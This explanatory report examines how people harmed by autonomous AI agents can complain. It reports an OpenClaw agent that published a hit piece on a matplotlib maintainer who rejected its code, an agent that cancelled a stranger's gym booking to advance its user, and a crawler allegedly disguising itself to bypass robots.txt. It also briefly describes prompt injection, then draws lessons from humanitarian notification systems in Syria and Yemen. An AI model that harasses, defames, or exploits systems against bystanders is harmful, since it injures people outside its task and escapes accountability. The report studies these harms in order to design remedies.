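# Complaint channels for third parties harmed by autonomous AI agents

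## Who is harmed, who is responsible, and why they rarely meet

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions in the world, such as sending messages, publishing web pages or running code, with little or no human approval of each step. Many of the people it affects never chose to deal with it. They have no contract with whoever runs it and no account with the company behind its model, and they often cannot find out who either is. A complaint channel lets such a person object to what an agent is doing and have an accountable person decide on the objection. Most agents have no such channel. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls the path to recourse "currently absent", because nobody has a technical means of linking the conduct a victim observes to the person who deployed the agent.

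An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it, sets its task and can stop it. The model vendor is the company whose servers run the AI model that the agent calls to read, decide or write. The hosting platform is the service where the agent's actions appear, such as the site that holds its account or serves its blog. An affected third party is anyone, other than the agent's operator or user, whom its actions harm or threaten.

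Each of these parties knows only part of what the agent does. In the model that Chocron and colleagues set out, the vendor receives the text of each call, returns an answer, and logs both along with the time, the session and the customer's account, but it does not see what the agent then does with the answer. The victim sees the scam call, the flood of traffic or the abusive post, but not which customer account is behind it. Knowledge was divided in this way even when the victim was Hugging Face, a large host of AI models, and the intruding agent belonged to OpenAI.

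| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The instructions, the agent's files and messages, and its actions, if the operator looks | Everything: the operator can rewrite the instructions or switch the agent off |
| Model vendor | Text passing in and out of its own model, tied to an account | Its own service to that account, by warning, throttling, suspending or terminating it |
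| Hosting platform | The agent's account and posts on that platform | That account and those posts |
| Developer of the agent software | Nothing, where the software runs on the operator's machine | Features of future versions, but no copy already running |
| Affected third party | The harm, and whatever name the agent uses | Its own dealings with the agent, by refusing or blocking it |

Only the operator can both see and stop everything the agent does, but the operator is also the only party the injured person cannot see. The vendor's row in the table no longer applies if the operator runs the model on private hardware, a case that Chocron and colleagues exclude from their proposal.

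Some operators intend the harm their agents cause and others don't, and a complaint channel has to account for both, even though the two cases can look identical from the outside. Chocron and colleagues give the example of an agent whose task is to keep customers from cancelling. It finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates into harassment, which its operator never intended. That operator may well stop the agent once they hear about it, so just getting the complaint to them could do a great deal of good. An operator who set out to harass people would ignore the same complaint, and the injured person would need to turn to the vendor, the platform or a court instead.

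### The MJ Rathbun case

The best-documented example of a stranger harmed in this way began with a minor code change to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. Volunteers maintain it, and users download it about 130 million times a month. One of the volunteers, the engineer Scott Shambaugh, had found a possible speed improvement and written it up as a "good first issue", a task set aside for newcomers to learn from. On 10 February 2026, by the date on Longterm Wiki's copy of the page, an account named crabby-rathbun submitted the change on GitHub, where matplotlib keeps its code. The account belonged to "MJ Rathbun", which disclosed on its website that it was an AI agent. Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib requires a human in the loop who can demonstrate an understanding of any new code.

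The agent replied with a link to a blog post that, according to the software developer Willison (2026), denounced Shambaugh for prejudice. Shambaugh described the post the next day in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts. The agent's post was titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" and ran to about 1,100 words. It used his past contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy, attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact. The agent had also searched the internet for personal information about him. In a second post, it drew lessons from the affair, including "Fight back".

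MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into an agent on the operator's own computer. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), OpenClaw works with any vendor's model and keeps all data on the user's machine, with no central server in between. *The Lobster in the Machine*, an explainer from the United Nations University, says that by default an OpenClaw agent wakes every 30 minutes, reads a checklist and decides whether anything needs doing. It can therefore keep acting while its operator sleeps. Both the operator and the agent can edit SOUL.md, the text file that sets out the agent's personality.

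Shambaugh did not know who the operator was. In an appeal preserved in full in AI Incident Database's *Report 6870*, he asked whoever had deployed the agent to get in touch, anonymously if they liked, and asked anyone unsure whether the agent was theirs to check. Nobody answered for days. With a reader's help, he then reconstructed the account's activity from GitHub's public records. The Shamblog's third post reports that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. During those hours it also apologised, though the attack stayed online, and it kept submitting code to other projects.

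Shambaugh's impression, not based on a survey, was that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog without reading his account or the original thread. This is consistent with how hard it usually is to check a fluent accusation. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations from Shambaugh that he had never written. It later admitted that an AI tool had fabricated them and retracted the article.

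About six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously on the agent's blog. The Shamblog's fourth post reproduces much of the statement. The operator called the agent a kind of social experiment, meant to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran in a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one, which kept the operator's personal data safe. The operator also switched it among several models from different vendors, so no single company saw everything it was doing.

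The operator supervised the agent only lightly, writing replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The version of the agent's SOUL.md that the operator published described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but it contained no instruction to harm anyone and none of the tricks people use to bypass a model's safety training. Its one firm rule, coarsely worded, was to treat people decently and keep private matters private.

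Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator directed or knowingly allowed it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a human was posing as one. The 59 hours of unbroken activity and the speed with which long, researched posts appeared make a human impostor less likely, but they are weaker evidence against the operator's involvement. In the actuary Jim Weiss's interview with him, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh pointed out that the attack took up only an hour or two of that time, and that someone could have been steering for part of it. Nobody can verify the operator's statement, and the operator had good reason to play down their own part.

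Shambaugh holds that the answer matters little to everyone else, since cheap and untraceable harassment is now possible either way. That seems right as a warning about the technology, but the answer matters a great deal to someone seeking relief. In the 75% case, a message to the operator might have ended the affair within an hour of being read. In the 20% case, the operator receiving that message would have been the attacker.

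### Why the ordinary remedies came too late

Most people would turn first to customer support, but support staff start by looking up an account, and Shambaugh had none to name. He did not know which company's model had produced the post. Models from several companies turned out to be involved, and a support desk at any one of them would have found at most a fragment of the activity in its logs. OpenClaw's developers could not have helped, because hundreds of thousands of people had already installed the software on their own computers and nobody could shut it off centrally. *Incident 1373* in the public AI Incident Database still lists the deployer as unknown and the model as an "unknown large language model".

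Terms of service offered him little more. They bind a company and its users, and a bystander cannot ordinarily invoke them, only report a breach and hope the company acts. The open-source rules in this case were unusually strict. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compared the AI policies of six software organisations and found matplotlib's enforcement language the strongest. The policy prohibits autonomous agents and threatens a ban and a report to GitHub. But a ban applies to an account, and a banned user can open another. The operator appears to have thought this recourse sufficient. In a passage of the statement that readers quoted, and which Thinking A.I.des' *Hit Agent* reproduces, the operator reasoned that at worst the maintainers could close the request and block the account. That would have kept unwanted code out of matplotlib, but it would have done nothing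 about a blog post.

SymPy, a mathematics library to which the same agent submitted code within days, had no rule that covered this case. SymPy had written its policy on the assumption that a human was using the AI tool and would answer for the result. After the incident, a member of its mailing list wrote that with an agent, "no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". Manita and Amari found the same assumption in three more of the six policies. Only LLVM, a project that builds programming tools, and matplotlib had policies that explicitly covered autonomous agents.

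Of the parties Shambaugh could name, GitHub was best placed to act. It held the agent's account and, as the blog's address shows, also hosted the page that carried the attack, so it could have taken down both. But Shambaugh asked GitHub's staff to leave the account in place so that a public record would remain. The remedy platforms can readily offer is deletion, which can destroy the evidence an injured person needs to be believed.

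The courts would have been slower still. Shambaugh told Weiss that he did not think the post was libellous, since the untrue parts did him no material harm and some of the damaging parts were technically true. To sue, he would first have had to identify a defendant by subpoenaing GitHub for an email address, then Google for the person behind it, and so on. If it takes a couple of years to get someone into a courtroom, he said, "that is too slow". Chocron and colleagues are more optimistic about individual cases, which they think investigators can solve with platform records, financial trails and legal process. They see the difficulty in the number of cases, because each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations. Both points can be true, since an investigation may identify the right person after a year, too late to prevent the damage from the post.

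*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". The paper applies 20 diagnostic questions to OpenClaw, drawing on its documentation, a security analysis and Shambaugh's account, and detects 17 of the 20 conditions it tests for. OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability along the whole supply chain. The agent went from submitting code to publishing an attack too quickly for any human overseer to intervene. It was also the only visible actor, so onlookers had no one else to blame.

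This describes Shambaugh's experience well, but Nguyen and colleagues call accountability "unachievable" only while the arrangement stays as it is. They allow that changing the arrangement can make accountability possible. The gaps in this case were fairly specific, since an operator existed, was in contact with the agent, and could switch it off.

The operator learned of the harm while it was still going on, because the agent reported that people on the matplotlib thread were reacting badly to its post. By the operator's own account, the only response was to tell the agent, "You should act more professional". The agent kept running until six days after the attack, and the operator's statement gave no reason for this. The lack of a contact address therefore doesn't fully explain why the two sides never met. The complaint reached the operator second-hand, through the software it concerned,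 and nothing obliged the operator to answer it. Shambaugh could ask directly for a shutdown only after the operator came forward. By the time he wrote his fourth post, the account had gone quiet.

He also described himself as a uniquely well-prepared target. The agent identified itself as an AI agent, and he recognised what it was, so he never feared that an unhinged stranger was coming after him. He knew the software, had already removed his personal details from data brokers, and could spend hours the same day writing a reply. Someone without those advantages would have fared worse. It is hard to say how many such people there are, because there is little evidence. As late as 14 November 2026, Matias (2026) was asking on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation.

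### Before, during and after

A person can object to an agent's conduct at three moments, and each calls for something different.

Before any harm occurs, people can object by giving notice that something should be left alone. The most developed practice of this kind is humanitarian deconfliction, in which aid workers tell armed forces where they are so as not to be attacked. Matplotlib's rule against autonomous agents was a modest version, and the agent submitted its code regardless. When Shambaugh closed the request, he tried again with an explanation written mostly for future agents that might read the page, to help them understand how the project expects contributors to behave. Giving notice takes little effort and protects many people at once, but it works only if operators build agents that look for it and obey it.

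While the harm is going on, an injured person who objects is asking for it to stop. They need someone who is awake and has power over the agent. The 59 hours of activity and the six days after the attack both belong to this phase.

After the harm is done, it can still be repaired through a correction, an apology, compensation or a changed instruction that spares the next person. The operator's statement included an apology, but only if the experiment had harmed Shambaugh. Courts mostly act at this stage, so they can be valuable and still be of no use to someone who is currently being harmed.

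A complaint channel is fast enough if it changes what the agent does before the avoidable part of the harm is done. The measure to watch is time to effect, the time between the first report of harm and the change in the agent's behaviour. Neither an acknowledgement, meaning a recorded confirmation that someone has received the complaint, nor a polite reply ends that period.

By that standard, no complaint channel could have prevented some of what happened to Shambaugh. The attack appeared within hours of the rejection, and until then he had nothing to complain about. The avoidable harm came later, as the post stayed up for days and persuaded readers, and submissions to other volunteers' projects continued. A channel that reached a responsible person on the day of the attack would have prevented much of this later harm, but one that took a week would have prevented almost none of it.

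Other harms leave far less time. In August 2026 Willison described an OpenClaw agent that was trying to move its user up the waiting list for an Australian gym. The agent found that the booking system let anyone cancel anyone's reservation, tried this on the person at the head of the list, and reported that its user had moved from fourth place to third. The cancellation took one server request, so no complaint could have stopped it partway, and the person who lost the place may not have known about it. But the loss could be reversed until the class began, so a channel that restored the place that afternoon would have been quick enough. How quickly a channel must respond depends on the harm, so no single response time will suit every agent.

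Getting from an injured stranger to a change in an agent's behaviour takes a series of steps, and a failure at any one of them can undo the rest:

1. People can tell operators in advance what an agent must not harm.
2. Those who give such notice can do so without arming anyone who would use the information against them.
3. When harm occurs, someone can link the observed action to the agent, the account and the operator behind it.
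4. The injured person can find out where to send a complaint, and can send it without being anybody's customer.
5. The complaint reaches a human being with the authority to stop the agent while there is still harm to prevent.
6. Someone weighs whether the complaint is true, and decides what to do in the meantime if that is not yet clear.
7. The operator, vendor or platform changes what the agent does and checks that the change has taken hold.
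8. If nobody answers, the injured person can turn to an outside body with the power to compel an answer.

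## Telling operators in advance what must not be harmed

Since at least the early 2000s, aid organisations have given the parties to a war advance notice of the locations of their people and buildings, so that whoever plans an attack can avoid them. This practice is called humanitarian deconfliction or, more recently, humanitarian notification. Many aid workers now avoid the word "deconfliction" because it was originally a military term for keeping allied units from firing on each other. Investigators have documented the practice's faults in unusual detail.

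Bebbington, Fang-Horvath and colleagues (2022), in *Reviewing Guidance and Perspectives on Humanitarian Notification Systems for Deconfliction*, studied 13 of these systems in 11 conflicts since 2011. They describe two processes. Aid workers are responsible for notification, and the armed forces are responsible for deconfliction, which means taking the notices into account when they plan. Even an aid organisation that notifies perfectly still depends entirely on the armed forces to do their part.

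Taking part is voluntary. An organisation may give notice of fixed sites, such as offices, warehouses and hospitals, or of movements, such as a convoy taking a certain road on a certain day. A fixed site can stay on a list for years after the aid workers have left. Because a movement is over in hours, notice of it is useless unless it arrives early. *Humanitarian Notification Systems (HNS)*, an explainer from the Norwegian Refugee Council, advises giving notice 24 hours ahead so that military planners can use it. From September 2014, the international coalition in Iraq and Syria accepted notice of fixed sites only. It had added movements by January 2015, when OCHA (2015) revised its guide.

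The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) runs most of the formal humanitarian notification systems. Allen Weiner and Bailey Ulbricht of Stanford Law School compare its approach with two others in *Humanitarian Notification Systems & Intentional Attacks Against Hospitals*, published in Articles of War. OCHA collects locations from many organisations and forwards them to the warring parties that take part. Some states collect locations through their own aid agencies, which pass them to that state's forces and often to its allies. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) talk directly to each warring party, often face to face.

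The direct approach takes more work. Gillard (2024), in *Enhancing the security of civilians in conflict*, a research paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, explains that MSF first negotiates its presence and safety with every armed party in the area, including rebel groups, and only then sends its coordinates. It also marks its buildings, because coordinates are of little use to a group without aircraft. A small local charity could hardly do all this. OCHA's system spares it this work, but the charity then has to trust OCHA to send its notice to the right people.

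### The procedure in Syria

OCHA set up its Syrian system in 2014. In August 2019, after attacks on listed sites in the north-west, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced a Board of Inquiry. In September, OCHA adopted a new seven-step procedure. The official summary of the Board's report lists the steps. Hamza's *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities*, in the Red Cross's online casebook, includes excerpts from that summary. The Board did not give reasons for the steps, but most of them address a recognisable kind of mistake.

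| Step | What happens | Mistake it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The organisation sends a standard form to one central email address | Missing details, and notices that get lost in one official's inbox |
| 2 | OCHA plots the coordinates on a map and sends the map back | Swapped digits, or a point that falls in the wrong village |
| 3 | The organisation confirms the location | An error by OCHA, or one that only people who know the building would notice |
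| 4 | OCHA gives the notice a reference number | Duplicates, and later confusion about which site a message concerns |
| 5 | OCHA sends the notice to the international coalition, Turkey, Russia and the two chairs of a diplomatic group on Syria, unless the organisation has asked it to tell only some of them | A party left out by oversight |
| 6 | OCHA asks each recipient for an acknowledgement | A notice that OCHA sent and then forgot |
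| 7 | Each recipient acknowledges the notice | Failed delivery, and any later claim that the notice never came |

Steps 2 and 3 do the most to improve the data, because they send the information back to the only people who can spot errors in it. None of the seven steps checks that a site really is a clinic. Articles of War explains that OCHA leaves that to the warring parties because the law already makes them responsible for what they attack. An acknowledgement shows only that somebody received the notice, and the officer who signs for it may never pass it to the people choosing targets.

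### What the Board of Inquiry found

The Board examined attacks that took place under the older procedure and found fault with nearly every part of that procedure. OCHA had forwarded coordinates exactly as it received them. The submitting organisation signed an assurance that the information was correct and was solely responsible for any errors. OCHA's written guidance did not explain in any detail how to establish a building's coordinates, so organisations used different methods.

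This was a weakness, but it does not seem to be what went wrong in the cases the Board examined. According to the passages that Hamza reproduces, the coordinates of the health centres at Rakaya and Kafr Nabutha and of a child protection centre in Ariha were all accurate. The problem was who received them. OCHA had notified Russia about these three sites, but not the coalition, Turkey or the two chairs, although its own guidance listed them all. For the Nayrab refugee camp, it notified the coalition and Turkey but not Russia. The Board thought that armed opposition groups or the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham had probably shelled the camp, and OCHA's guidance did not provide for notifying armed opposition groups.

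OCHA also did not notify the Syrian government directly. It expected Russia to pass the information on, but the Board could not establish whether Russia had done so. The Board thought it highly probable that the Syrian government or its allies had bombed two of the sites, Rakaya and Ariha.

A record of receipt would have helped, but OCHA did not keep one consistently. Its staff told the Board that they normally asked for acknowledgements, but the written guidance did not require this, and the Board found that OCHA had not done it systematically. The guidance also contained no rule for responding to an attack on a listed site, although OCHA had developed a practice of telling the parties and requesting an investigation.

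Even the purpose of the system was unclear. OCHA's guidance described it as a way to "identify and protect" aid workers and their sites, but OCHA also warned organisations not to treat it as a "protection tool". Some organisations thought it replaced the laws of war. The Board concluded that these faults had led organisations to mistrust the system, and attacks on listed sites had made the mistrust worse.

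Guterres sent the summary of the 185-page report to the Security Council in April 2020, as UN News (2020) reported at the time. The Board recommended that OCHA:

- rename the system a "Humanitarian Notification Mechanism", to mark it off from the law itself;
- notify all parties directly, the Syrian government included, unless an organisation formally asks it not to for security reasons;
- bring in the relevant armed opposition groups;
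- ask every party for an acknowledgement, every time;
- list particular buildings inside a refugee camp and not the whole camp.

The summary also recommended steps to take after an attack. Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital Attacks Inquiry* lists these as reporting attacks, telling the affected organisations what OCHA has done about them, and keeping better records. The centre thought the Board was wrong on the main point, because telling more parties which sites must not be harmed helps nobody if one of those parties wants to attack hospitals.

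### The Egeland panel and OCHA's practice since

Guterres appointed a panel of three to advise him rather than adopting the recommendations outright. He called some of the issues complex, including which parties should receive the information. The panel's chair was Jan Egeland, a former head of UN humanitarian affairs who now leads the Norwegian Refugee Council. The United Nations' *Independent Senior Advisory Panel on Humanitarian Deconfliction in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2021) announced the panel that January. Its members had already begun work and were due to report by 10 May, according to UN Geneva's *Senior panel probing violations in Syria, examining new measures to safeguard humanitarians* (2021).

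The UN has not published the panel's lessons. Egeland's own organisation, the NRC, writes that OCHA built them into its procedures in other countries, "notably Yemen". It is hard to tell which changes came from the panel, because OCHA issued a new procedure for Yemen in March 2021 and a new note on Syria in April, before the panel's deadline. Both already made the legal point that the Board had found missing. OCHA's *Humanitarian Notification System* (2023), a later training document, describes how the system works in Yemen. Organisations submit notices through an online platform, and an OCHA team reviews each one before it goes to a Saudi committee, which sends feedback by the same route.

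OCHA adopted the new name, but telling every party proved harder. Syria never joined the arrangements, and when Russia left them in 2020, the system lost its only link, however doubtful, to the Syrian air force.

The recommendation on acknowledgements is the most disputed. Gillard, writing for Chatham House four years after the Board, advises against any procedure that requires an acknowledgement. She reports that armed forces in several countries came to treat a convoy's notice as having no effect until they acknowledged it, so they could block aid by not answering. The UN's security rules made this worse, because UN staff had to wait for the acknowledgement. An evaluation of the aid effort in Yemen, cited by the NRC, found that organisations without proof of notification often had trouble moving at all, even though the system was supposed to be voluntary.

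The Board and Gillard have different concerns, and it seems possible to satisfy both. OCHA can ask for an acknowledgement, record it, and follow up if none arrives, without making anything depend on the reply. The convoy would then still leave without an acknowledgement, and its absence would count against the party that didn't reply.

OCHA still relies on this method. It runs an online portal for Ukraine, and its *Civil-Military Coordination & Humanitarian Notification System (HNS)* provides separate templates for fixed sites and road journeys. In Lebanon, where fighting escalated on 2 March 2026, aid organisations had completed 40 movements with the system's support by 6 April, according to OCHA's *Lebanon Flash Update No. 15* (2026). By then, OCHA had extended coverage to the area north of the Litani River. The number of completed movements had reached 131 by mid-May, according to OCHA's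 *Lebanon Flash Update No. 26* (2026).

None of these figures shows whether giving notice makes anyone safer. OCHA's *Lebanon* (2026), an update from July, also reports 221 attacks on health care since 2 March, with 135 health workers killed, but it does not separate sites that had given notice from those that hadn't. Evidence that notice works is lacking elsewhere too. The UN's humanitarian chief once described the Yemen system as "largely effective", but Global Observatory's *Improving “Notification” Critical to Safe Humanitarian Work* (2019) notes that listed premises there were still hit. The aid professionals consulted by Bebbington and colleagues asked for a way to measure whether the systems work. Few of the people consulted were soldiers, so there is also little evidence of what armies do with the notices.

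### The duty comes first

An army must not attack a hospital, whether or not anyone has told it where the hospital is. The laws of war allow attacks only on military targets and require attackers to do everything feasible to check what they are about to hit. Notifying them of a site's location makes checking easier. But according to OCHA's 2021 procedure for Yemen, which Bebbington and colleagues quote, notification "is not a prerequisite for protection", and leaving a site off the list, or removing it, has no legal effect.

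Armies have nevertheless used the lists as an excuse. The Chatham House paper recounts that when the Saudi-led coalition struck a detention facility in Yemen in 2022, its officials defended the strike by saying nobody had notified them of the facility. The NRC therefore advises aid workers to avoid the common term "no-strike list" for a list of places that must not be attacked, because it suggests that anything else may be struck.

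Organisations that fear this tend to list everything they can. In Yemen the list grew to more than 28,000 entries, including cement factories and, at times, restaurants that UN staff were visiting. Gillard doubts that any army can use so many entries effectively. Officials are also reluctant to delete an entry because they could be blamed if somebody then bombed the site. Gillard recommends keeping lists short, limiting them to places that aid organisations control, and cleaning them up regularly.

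Being listed doesn't guarantee protection either. A warehouse that fighters have filled with weapons can become a lawful target even though an aid organisation once listed it. But an entry does establish that the other side knew, or could have known, about the site. Weiner and Ulbricht suggest in Articles of War that providing such evidence could become the main purpose of the lists where a party ignores the law. A stored confirmation of receipt would make it much harder to call an attack a mistake. They also note that a party may refuse to take part in a system that collects evidence against it.

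### Refusals that software can read

The oldest way to give software advance notice is robots.txt, a text file that a website's owner places at a fixed address on the site. It lists the parts of the site that crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, should leave alone. Web developers adopted the convention in the 1990s, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, made it a formal standard in 2022. A crawler that follows the standard reads the file before fetching anything else and should not rely on a saved copy for more than a day.

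In some ways this works better than OCHA's system. The owner writes the file directly, so no intermediary can lose it, and every crawler can find it. The site's logs show who fetched the file and what they fetched afterwards, so an owner can often catch a crawler breaking the rules. But the default is the opposite of the one in the laws of war. If a site has no robots.txt file, the standard lets crawlers take everything. It also states that the file does not control access, so the file cannot block a crawler that ignores it.

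The logs are useful only if crawlers identify themselves accurately. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reported a test of whether they do. Its engineers registered new domains, barred all crawlers from them in robots.txt, and asked Perplexity, an AI search service, what the sites contained. Perplexity's answers included details from the barred pages, and Cloudflare said that some of the visits came from software posing as an ordinary web browser. In the same test, ChatGPT's crawler read the file and stopped. Perplexity disputed Cloudflare's account of the traffic, and Cloudflare was not neutral because it sells tools for blocking crawlers. The test also covered only two services, so it cannot show how agents in general behave.

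Perplexity also made an argument that matters more for agents, that an assistant fetching a page a user has just requested is acting for that user and is not a crawler. If that is right, robots.txt does not apply to most of what agents do, because an agent that books, buys, phones or submits code is nearly always acting on someone's behalf.

Do-not-contact lists work differently, since the law can require callers to consult them. In the United States, telemarketers must check their numbers against the National Do Not Call Registry at least every 31 days, and regulators can fine those who don't. The registry covers only sales calls to personal numbers, so it doesn't protect business lines or people whom an agent calls for some other reason.

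People can also write a refusal in ordinary language and count on agents to read it, though matplotlib's rule did not stop MJ Rathbun. Even a well-meaning operator has a reason to make an agent ignore such text. In prompt injection, attackers plant instructions on web pages for agents to follow, and the standard defence is to make the agent treat everything it reads there as information and never as a command. An agent with this defence treats a request to stay away the same way.

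One solution is to put refusals in a fixed place, in a format that can express nothing else. An operator can let an agent obey a file that can only list numbers not to call, because the worst a forger can do is prevent a call. A blocked call can still do harm, for instance if a competitor registers a shop's number to cut the shop off from its suppliers, so somebody has to check who is making each entry.

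### A clinic registers its phone line

Suppose that a small clinic has a line for urgent calls from patients. AI agents keep ringing it to confirm opening hours, compare prices and sell software, and each call keeps a patient waiting. The clinic wants to tell the operators of such agents, none of whom it knows, to leave this line alone. No registry of this kind exists for agents, but one modelled on OCHA's procedure might hold an entry like this:

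| Field | The clinic's entry | Why the registry asks |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | CL-0417 | Everyone can cite the same entry later |
| Number | +1 202 555 0142 | One line, not every number the clinic owns |
| Use | Urgent calls from patients, day and night | An operator can see what a stray call would disrupt |
| Refusal | No automated calls or texts, including AI voices | Leaves no room to argue that an agent is not a robocaller |
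| Exceptions | Tests that the clinic has requested in writing | Keeps useful calls working |
| Contact | The practice manager, on a different number | Questions about the entry do not tie up the line |
| Confirmed | 1 December 2026 | Shows how fresh the entry is |
| Expires | 1 December 2027 | Someone has to look at it again |

The registry first rings the number and reads out a code, which the manager types into the form. This catches a wrong digit and stops a stranger from registering someone else's line. To check that the line belongs to a clinic, a staff member looks the clinic up in a public register of health providers and rings the number printed there. The registry then sends the whole entry back to the manager for confirmation, as OCHA does with its maps.

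Next, the registry sends the entry to every operator and calling service that has signed up. Each returns an acknowledgement with the time and the version of the list it now holds. If one doesn't respond, the registry follows up and keeps a record, but the refusal applies as soon as it is published. Otherwise an operator could keep calling by never acknowledging the entry, much as armies have held up convoys by not replying to notices.

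An acknowledgement from an operator's office doesn't show that the entry has reached the agent that makes the calls. The registry can test this by adding a few of its own numbers to the list and seeing who calls them, much as companies that rent out mailing lists have long used decoy addresses. If an operator downloads the list only once a month, as the Do Not Call rules roughly allow, the clinic could keep getting calls for another month. An agent that checks each number just before dialling would stop calling the same day.

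Entries expire because clinics move and phone companies reassign their old numbers. A month before the expiry date, the registry writes to the manager, and if it hears nothing, it rings the line. If the clinic answers, the entry runs for another year. If someone else answers, the registry deletes it. If nobody picks up, it is safer to keep the entry for a while and mark it as unconfirmed, because an operator loses one call to an unnecessary refusal, while a missing refusal could keep a patient from getting through. But the registry can't keep unconfirmed entries forever, or its list will end up like the one in Yemen.

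A second clinic may never have heard of the registry. When an agent calls it and a recorded greeting gives the clinic's name and says the line is for urgent cases, the agent has all the information the list would have supplied, and its operator should have configured it to hang up. In the United States, federal law already prohibits most artificial-voice calls to a health facility's emergency line without the facility's consent, whether or not the number is on a list.

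## When shared information is used against those who shared it

A registry like the clinic's works if the operators who receive its entries want to avoid harming people. Aid workers in north-west Syria could not count on that. They gave their hospitals' coordinates, through OCHA, to Russia, the main ally of a government that had been attacking hospitals since 2011. Air strikes later hit some of the hospitals whose coordinates they had shared.

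In April 2018, twelve organisations with sixty clinics in opposition territory joined the list together, knowing the risk. According to The Century Foundation (2019), they made it clear that they did not trust Russia or Syria to obey the laws of war, but they hoped that listing would deter attacks. OCHA had assured them that it would monitor and report any that happened. Others felt they had little choice. Munzer al-Khalil, the head of the health directorate in opposition-held Idlib, told The New York Times that many donors would not support a facility unless it joined (reprinted in Asharq Al-Awsat as *The UN Failed to Save Hospitals in Syria*).

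### The attacks of 2019

In April 2019 a truce collapsed, and Syrian government forces attacked the opposition's last stronghold with Russian support. On 5 and 6 May, aircraft bombed four hospitals within twelve hours, all of them on the list. The New York Times traced the strikes to Russian pilots in an investigation published that October and reprinted in SBS's *12 Hours. Four Syrian hospitals bombed. Evidence reveals one culprit* (2019).

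The reporters got the time of each strike from witnesses, social media posts and the charities that supported the hospitals. They checked these times against the logs of spotters, who watch for warplanes and warn civilians, and then against thousands of Russian air force radio transmissions that anonymous observers had recorded. At 2:32 p.m. on 5 May, a ground controller read out coordinates that matched the exact location of Nabad al Hayat, a surgical hospital that had recently moved underground. Six minutes later the pilot reported seeing the target, and at 2:40 he confirmed that he had released his weapons. Local journalists who were expecting an attack filmed three bombs going through the roof.

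The staff of Nabad al Hayat had left three days earlier. A doctor at Kafr Nabl Surgical Hospital, three miles away, said the bombs came there without warning. Four strikes about five minutes apart killed a man standing outside, and his brother later died of his injuries.

Estimates of how many listed sites came under attack vary. By mid-September the UN human rights office had counted 54 hospitals and clinics attacked in opposition territory since late April, and the World Health Organization knew of at least seven that were on the list. The Times later used relief groups' data and public statements to compile its own list of 182 notified sites. Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of them since April, all hospitals or clinics.

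That summer, Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that many aid groups, including MSF, had stopped sharing coordinates with the UN. In *Briefing to the Security Council on the humanitarian situation in Syria*, OCHA's head, Lowcock (2019), said on 30 July that the system was "not proving effective" in protecting those who used it. He had asked his staff to meet the aid organisations again and decide whether to keep sending new locations to the warring parties.

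### What the Board of Inquiry concluded

Guterres asked his Board to examine seven incidents, and it reached a view on six. The table combines the extracts in Hamza's casebook entry with an iNFOnews report on the summary. The quoted words are the Board's terms for how confident it was.

| Site and date in 2019 | Who the Board thought responsible | Confidence | When OCHA notified Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
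| Secondary school, Madiq Castle, 28 April | Syrian government or its allies | "highly probable" | Never; the school was not on the list |
| Health centre, Rakaya, 3 May | Syrian government | "highly probable" | January 2019 |
| Health centre, Kafr Nabutha, 7 May | Syrian government and its allies | "plausible" | March 2018 |
| Nayrab refugee camp, 14 May | Armed opposition groups or Hayat Tahrir al-Sham | "probable" | Never; OCHA told the coalition and Turkey |
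| Hospital, As-Suqylabiyah, 26 May | No finding | None | Never; neither listed nor UN-supported, so the Board dropped the case |
| Surgical hospital, Kafr Nabl, 4 July | Syrian government or its allies | "highly probable" | February 2018 |
| Child protection centre, Ariha, 28 July | Syrian government or its allies | "highly probable" | September 2018 |

A finding of "highly probable" was still not conclusive. The Board never visited the sites because Syria did not answer its requests. Only four states gave it information, all of it limited, according to *UN refrains from directly blaming Russia for Syria hospital attacks*, a news report on the summary.

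The Board also avoided the strikes with the strongest evidence against Russia. At Kafr Nabl it examined the attack of 4 July, but not those of 5 May and November, which The New York Times had traced to Russian aircraft. It did not blame Russia for the school bombing either, although the newspaper had published evidence that a Russian plane carried it out. Diplomats said Russia had pressed Guterres not to release the conclusions, according to the newspaper's *U.N. Inquiry Into Syria Bombings Is Silent on Russia's Role* (2020).

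Syria argued in its defence that the sites were no longer hospitals. Its ambassador wrote to the Security Council on 16 July 2019 that terrorist groups had taken over all health facilities in Idlib and turned them into military posts, prisons and arms depots. According to Lowcock, the letter covered 119 hospitals but named only a few. One of those had worked as a hospital since December 2014, and the UN was still helping to support it.

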